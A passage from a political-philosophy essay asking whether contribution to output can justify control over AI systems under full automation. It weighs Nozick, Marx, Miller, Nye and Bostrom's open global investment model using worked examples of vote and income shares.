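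An agreement for mutual advantage might still leave people badly off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that contractarian reasoning can justify totalitarian government if life without an agreement is bad enough. Hobbes thought people would give up their right to judge their own disputes in return for peace. Hungry people might likewise accept an owner's permanent control of all AI systems in exchange for food. Both sides would gain, so it would be hard to explain what was wrong with the agreement using a theory based only on mutual advantage. Rawls rejected this way of thinking, which he summed up as "to each according to his threat advantage."

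### Contributing as a good in itself

So far, contribution has mattered because of what it might earn, but people could also need it for its own sake. If they do, someone replaced by machines has lost a good, and may have a claim to get it back or receive something in its place.

Althorpe and Finneron-Burns ask what people would lose if machines took over most work, paid and unpaid. They consider income, skills, community, meaning, and social contribution. A basic income could replace wages. People could develop skills in sport or music, find community among friends, and find meaning in art, politics or religion.

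Social contribution is different because they define work as activity that others need or find useful for their life plans. They reject the idea that people could keep contributing by playing games together. Someone might build houses as a hobby, but if machines can build a house for anyone who needs one, the hobby is no more necessary to society than golf.

They nevertheless doubt that losing this good would matter much. They argue that people value contributing because people depend on one another. If machines ended that dependence, people might base their self-respect on other things. In their view, anyone who insists that contribution will always matter has to explain why. They also take seriously the suspicion that present attitudes to work come partly from an inherited work ethic.

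Their argument assumes that machines would end people's dependence on each other. In the factory town, automation has ended only the owners' dependence, and the residents rely on the factory's goods as much as they ever did. Being unnecessary to the people one depends on could damage self-respect even in a society with no work ethic. Common ownership of the machines would make the argument more convincing, since the residents would then depend on something they partly owned.

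Celentano (2023), in *Labor automation for fair cooperation*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion about what to do. She thinks it is far from certain that work will end, and wants societies to direct automation so that it provides meaningful work for everyone. She argues that even with guaranteed incomes, what people do affects their character and ambitions, and somebody still has to do the unpleasant jobs that machines can't. She adds that people would probably not want to automate child care or teaching fully, even if they could. Her proposal is about people and machines working together, so it offers less guidance for an economy in which machines need no human help.

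Althorpe and Finneron-Burns also think the remaining work raises a question of justice, because women do most of the care today. More free time might not change this. They cite Australian figures in which stay-at-home fathers spent 19 hours a week on child care, while their partners, who had paid jobs, spent 21. They suggest requiring everyone to do a fair share, perhaps through a civilian care service. Nearly everyone would then do something that others needed, though those who needed it most would be children and the elderly, who have little to offer in return.

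## Whether the near-zero share discredits contribution as a basis for controlling AI

Even if everyone worked in a care service, their work would be a tiny part of an automated economy's output, so the contribution principle would give them almost no say over AI. Anyone who still wants to base control of AI on contribution has to answer the reductio. The boldest answer is to reject its third premise and accept that most people have no claim to a say.

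### Accepting that producers decide

Suppose a woman builds a windmill alone on her own hill, from timber that anyone could have cut. Her neighbors have no right to vote on whether it grinds wheat or saws planks, because they did nothing to build it and it leaves them no worse off. Someone might apply the same reasoning to a fully automated economy and conclude that whoever produces everything is entitled to make all the decisions.

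But the woman built her mill, while an owner like Nora, who inherited her data center, may have done no work, so justifying Nora's control over AI requires a theory of property.

The libertarian philosopher Nozick (1974) argues in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* that people are entitled to what they acquire without violating anyone's rights, and to what others freely give or sell them. In his view, they needn't deserve these things or have contributed anything.

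Nozick also denies that people have a right to a say in every decision that seriously affects them. One of his examples in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* is an orchestra that could earn good money only while Arturo Toscanini conducted it. The musicians would have lost their jobs if he retired, but Nozick holds that they had no right to vote on it. He also holds that people who borrow a bus for a year don't gain a say over it by coming to depend on it. In a footnote, he adds that someone who founds a private town on legitimately acquired land need not give the people who choose to live there any part in running it.

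Nozick's theory sets a limit, which he adapts from Locke, as Gauthier later did. Nobody may take something out of common use if this leaves others worse off than they would have been with access to it. The owner of the only water hole in a desert can't charge whatever he likes, even if the other holes dried up through no fault of his, and the owner of an island can't order a shipwrecked sailor off it. But a researcher who makes a drug from easily available chemicals may refuse to sell it except on his own terms, because others can still get the chemicals.

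An AI company that builds its machines from plentiful materials resembles the researcher. An owner who has bought up all the farmland and energy resembles the owner of the water hole, and would have to let the workers in case B make a living. But Nozick gives the sailor only a right to stay on the island, not a vote on how to run it. Nye (2020), in *Technological Displacement and the Duty to Increase Living Standards*, uses a stronger version of the limit to argue that even libertarians should support workers displaced by automation. In his example, the first of five shipwrecked people to reach an island fences it off and lets the others ashore only on terrible terms. Nye concludes that people whose holdings trace back to such an acquisition must help others escape destitution if they can do so fairly easily. Like the sailor's right, this duty protects people's living standards without giving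 them control.

Full automation weakens Nozick's position. In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, he concedes that if goods fell from heaven like manna, there might be more reason to look for a fair pattern in who has what. He sets this case aside because people have to make things, so things come into the world already belonging to someone. Under full automation, people would no longer have to make them. Goods would still come with owners, because the machines have owners, but the owners' claims would rest on titles to machines and hardly at all on anyone's work.

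The other weakness concerns force. The musicians could look for other jobs, and the borrowers could go back to living without a bus, but people have no such alternative when AI systems police every street. Nozick treats firms that use force as a special case because he thinks one of them can become a monopoly in a way that other businesses can't. He wanted such a monopoly to do no more than protect people's rights, so even his theory would not let its owner decide everything.

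Someone can still consistently reject the third premise, because it is a moral judgment that no argument can force them to accept. But Nozick rejects it by appealing to property, which does not show that contribution is a good basis for control.

### Counting past contributions

The first premise counts only what people add once machines can do everything, but a defender of claims based on contribution could also count what they added before. People wrote the texts that AI systems learned from, built the power stations, and paid the taxes that, as Nye points out, funded much AI research. He argues that libertarians, who regard most taxation as theft, should conclude that workers are owed restitution from the state or from those who have gained most from AI. Someone who accepts taxation could instead compare the workers to early investors who never received their shares.

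On this view, a society should fix everyone's share of control when it builds the AI systems, in proportion to what each person has contributed by then. If workers and machines each accounted for half of output at that point, the workers would get half the votes and keep them.

Suppose Marta drove a truck for 30 years until a machine took over her route in March, and her society sets people's shares of control over AI in June. If it counts only current work, Marta gets nothing, while a colleague whose route will be automated in July gets a full share. The order in which a company automates its routes is a poor reason for that difference. The rule therefore has to count whole careers, which gives Marta a large share but leaves a 20-year-old trainee with almost none.

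It has more trouble with Leo, who is born a year after the shares are fixed. He has contributed nothing and will never have the chance to contribute much. If he and everyone born after him get no share, no one alive will have one after about a century. If he inherits his grandparents' shares, his say depends on their careers, and he is an heir like Nora. The society could give every newborn an equal share, which seems fairer, but it would no longer be rewarding contribution.

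It is also unclear which machines the workers' votes should cover. Suppose the workers receive half the votes over the first 100 units of compute, and the total later grows to 99,900. If their votes cover only the original machines, they control 50 units, or about 0.05 percent of the total. If their votes also cover everything those machines help to build, a single generation's work permanently determines who has control.

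Nozick's view of patents suggests a compromise. He would limit a patent to roughly the time others would have needed to make the same invention independently. By that reasoning, a company that built its AI system two years ahead of its rivals would have a special claim for about two years. Humanity as a whole had no rival that would have built AI in its place, so its claim might not expire. But that claim belongs to everyone together and doesn't settle how to divide control among them.

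Past contribution is a good reason to compensate Marta. It can also support the first generation's demand for voting shares while that generation still has leverage. It cannot be a lasting basis for control, because it gives later generations either no say or only an inherited say.

### Keeping the principle for rewards only

A defender can also accept the reductio's conclusion and limit the principle to pay. A surgeon may earn five times as much as a hospital porter because she contributes more, but that doesn't entitle her to five votes in an election or to choose where the porter lives. Authority over the porter, unlike higher pay, would take decisions about his own life away from him, so it needs a justification that he could accept, and her surgical skill does not provide one.

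A very small share also affects income and control differently. Suppose everyone in the economy with 100 workers gets one vote for each unit of output that they or their compute adds.

| Compute | Workers' share of output | Income per worker | Income per worker with 1 percent of compute's income added | Workers' votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 1 | 1.01 | 100 of 200 |
| 99,900 | 0.1% | 1 | 10.99 | 100 of 100,000 |

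A tiny share of a very large output can provide a good living. In the second row, for example, a 1 percent tax on income from compute would make each worker about eleven times as rich.

Growth doesn't make up for a shrinking share of votes. With half the votes, the workers could block any decision that needed a majority. With 0.1 percent, they can't block anything the owners agree on. If there were 100,000 votes and two owners held 49,950 each, the workers' 100 votes could decide the outcome when the owners disagreed. But with three equal owners, any two would have a majority, so the workers' votes would never decide anything.

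Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, gives an extreme example of how much a small share of wealth could provide. If one slightly generous person owned 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1 percent of them, everyone alive could have ten solar systems. But someone who held all the votes over AI could give away 0.1 percent of those votes and still make every decision. Bostrom treats participation in governance separately from a share of the wealth.

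Even if the principle covers only rewards, those rewards can buy influence. If owners receive nearly all the income, they can pay for lobbyists, media companies and more machines. Nozick's answer would be to keep the state so small that it had little power worth buying. That would not help if the owners' machines already gave them the power that people usually seek from a state.

The limit can work only if a society separates income from authority, as it does when it forbids the sale of votes and court verdicts. Owners could then receive the income from their machines but could not freely decide what the machines do to other people. This would greatly restrict ownership, but it is consistent with paying people for what they contribute.

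### Contribution as one principle among several

Few people think that only contribution matters. A pluralist would weigh it against considerations such as need and equality, and could say that the second premise refers to a principle nobody should apply on its own.

A simple way to do this for income is to average each person's contribution with an equal share, as the egalitarian Shapley values do. In the economy with 99,900 units of compute, suppose one owner has all the compute and the two parts have equal weight. The 100 workers would together receive 49.55 percent of the income instead of 0.1 percent, which would make them all rich. But if the same formula distributed votes, the owner would have 50.45 percent of them and win every vote.

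Equality would need slightly more than half the weight to prevent this. Important decisions could instead require both sides' consent, but the workers' veto would then be based on something other than how much they contribute.

David Miller avoids weights by assigning different principles to different relationships. In *Principles of Social Justice*, he argues that people in a close community, such as a family, should share according to need. He thinks people who work together mainly for economic gain should be rewarded for what they contribute, and people who share a state should have equal rights as citizens. If AI systems produce a country's food and patrol its streets, people seem to have a say in what those systems do much more as citizens than as business partners. Under Miller's view, contribution can therefore remain a basis for pay but have little role in deciding who controls such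 systems.

In *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, Marx argues that communist society would at first reward people for their work, and would distribute goods according to need only once wealth is abundant and people work because they want to. Full automation could provide the abundance, although few people's work would still be necessary.

In the first phase of communism, Marx already sets aside part of the product for people who can't work. He meant this for a minority, but in an automated economy nearly everyone would live on it. His rules on ownership matter more for the question of control. Society owns the means of production in both phases and individuals can own only consumer goods, so working longer entitles someone to more of those goods but gives them no larger claim to the means of production.

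Marx also rejects the Gotha draft's claim that labor is the source of all wealth, because nature is a source too. He argues that people who own nothing but their ability to work can live only with the permission of those who own what work requires. He objects to this dependence, and his objection would apply even more strongly to people whose work nobody needed.

### Whether full automation is too extreme a test

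Nearly every moral principle gives a bad answer in some extreme case. In an example from Plato, a man borrows a weapon from a friend, who goes mad and then asks for it back. The borrower shouldn't return it, but nobody infers that people may keep whatever they borrow. A defender of rewarding contribution could likewise argue that a bad answer under full automation doesn't discredit the principle. People have rewarded contribution in societies where they needed each other's work, and judgments about a world where nobody's work is needed may be unreliable.

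Nozick noticed a general problem with arguing from examples. If an example is far from the disputed case, a person can accept the verdict on it without changing their mind about the case. If it is very close, their view of the case will influence how they judge the example. The automated factory example has both problems, because some readers will think one town is too unlike the world economy, and others will base their view of what the residents should have on who they think should control AI.

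But whether a case is a fair test of a rule depends on the rule's purpose. The duty to return borrowed things is meant for everyday life, so an exception for a friend who has gone mad does it little harm. A rule for evacuating a ship has to work when the ship is sinking, however rarely that happens. Full automation may be a remote case for a rule about wages in a bakery, but a rule for controlling AI systems that can do all productive work has to handle it.

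A defender could propose contribution only as a rule for today's AI systems, which can't yet do everything. That would be more plausible, but workers would lose most of their control well before their share nears zero. In the 100-worker economy, they have only a tenth of the votes when compute reaches 900. People who gain control during the transition could also use it to choose the rules that come afterwards.

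Equal voting fails in extreme cases too, such as when a majority votes to enslave a minority. Constitutions deal with this by protecting rights that no majority may remove. A similar protection could guarantee everyone some control under the contribution principle, but only by giving people a say whether or not they contributed.

### Two conclusions that fit the argument

If none of these replies saves contribution as a basis for control, it may never have been a sound basis. Or it may be sound only while people depend on one another's work, a dependence that machines would end. Both conclusions rule it out under full automation, but only the second allows that a worker today may have a claim to some control because others need her work.

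We can tell them apart by considering someone whose work isn't necessary in a society where most people's work still is. A man who has been unable to work since birth depends on others who don't depend on his output. If his claim to vote is as strong as a nurse's, her claim can't get its strength from her work. Many countries once limited the vote to people who owned property or paid enough tax, and hardly anyone now defends those limits.

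Another test is to change how much people contribute without changing their need for each other. Suppose ten bakers run a cooperative and one bakes twice as much bread as each of the others. She might fairly earn more, but it is less clear that she should have two votes on when the bakery opens. If each baker should have one vote, control should not be proportional to contribution, though mutual dependence may still matter.

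If the bakery would close without yeast from a foreign supplier, the supplier can bargain for a higher price. But the bakery's dependence on her doesn't seem to give her a right to vote on its opening hours, which hardly affect her.

The best evidence for the narrower conclusion comes from joint ventures. Intelsat, an international organization that built a satellite communications network, gave member countries votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. Bostrom discusses it as a possible model for AI. Allocating votes this way seems reasonable for a business that needs money from all its partners, particularly since other countries could build their own networks, as the Soviet Union and its allies did. Even so, Intelsat had a second chamber in which every country had one vote.

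These cases suggest that contribution can be a fair basis for control within a venture that people are free to leave, but was never a sound basis for authority over people's lives in general. Someone who thinks taxpayers should have more votes than the unemployed will disagree, but they have to defend that view for today's society as well as for a fully automated one.

This also explains the factory town differently. The residents had a claim to a say because they lived beside the factory and relied on it. Their work gave them the leverage to insist on that say, so it was easy to mistake the work for the basis of the claim. If this explanation is right, automation removes their leverage but leaves their claim as strong as before.

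### Control that follows investment

In Bostrom's open global investment model, one or more corporations develop artificial general intelligence, and people all over the world can buy voting shares in them. Governments regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. Bostrom calls this basically the status quo, and he proposes it for comparison with other plans rather than out of great confidence in it.

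His main reasons for giving investors control are that property law is well tested and that powerful people who own shares will want to protect the arrangement instead of fighting over it. He does not claim that investors deserve control because they contribute capital, so the reductio doesn't refute his proposal, though it would refute a defense of it which held that investors had earned their control.

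The outcome may still conflict with the third premise. Bostrom grants that people in poorer countries would have "very little influence per person" but asks what the realistic alternative is. A project nationalized by the United States would exclude the 95.8 percent of humanity who live elsewhere. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Bostrom estimates it at about 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's stock ownership and 0.96 for the national project, even if all Americans had equal influence over it.

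This comparison is a better guide to who would receive income than to who would have control. If Americans had equal votes in a national project, a majority would be just over half of them, or about 2.1 percent of humanity. By Bostrom's figures, the richest 1 percent own almost half of the world's wealth, and stocks are probably more concentrated than wealth overall. If shares in AI companies followed the same pattern, roughly the richest 1 percent could outvote everyone else. So his model could spread profits more widely than a national project while letting a smaller group make the decisions. However, as he warns, Americans might not have equal influence over a national project, and non-Americans would have no vote in it.

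Special voting shares could concentrate control further. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, ordinary shares carry one vote each and founders' shares carry 1,000. In a company with 990 ordinary shares and ten founders' shares, the founders would receive 1 percent of the profits and have about 91 percent of the votes.

The same device could help the public if a government or charity held the special shares and let people vote on how to use them. Bostrom suggests that such institutions could buy shares for those too poor to invest. He also describes data centers that would keep running only while enough countries sent them signed messages. He proposes this mainly to protect investors from a government that might seize the company, but it could also let countries stop harmful uses of AI regardless of how much they had invested.

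Bostrom intends his model for the period before superintelligence and expects that governance may have to change fundamentally afterwards. He says the model could still shape the conditions from which later arrangements start. Many people still earn wages before superintelligence and could buy shares, but those without savings would have to rely on governments and charities for any influence over those later arrangements.

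### Compute as a public resource

Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource like land. If the 100 workers shared the income from 99,900 units equally, each would receive a wage of 1 and another 999 without having to show that they had contributed anything.

Land is an imperfect comparison because people make computers. The first owners could reasonably expect compensation for their investment. Their claim to later machines would be weaker if other machines had designed and built them, since those would be more like the manna in Nozick's example.

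Under such a plan, a government could pay everyone a generous dividend while a few officials, or the companies that rented the machines, decided what the machines did. In a footnote on Marxism, Nozick remarks that attention to "who actually controls resources" might have kept people from believing that public ownership would abolish classes. He opposed public ownership, but people who favor it have just as much reason to heed the warning.

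The plan would give people control as well as income only if an elected body had real power over the largest uses of compute, and officials and AI systems obeyed it. Each citizen could have one vote, regardless of how much they had invested or produced. The plan would also have to define the public that owned the compute. If most of the compute were in a few countries and belonged only to their citizens, the rest of humanity would have no vote, and the plan would still fail the test set by the third premise.
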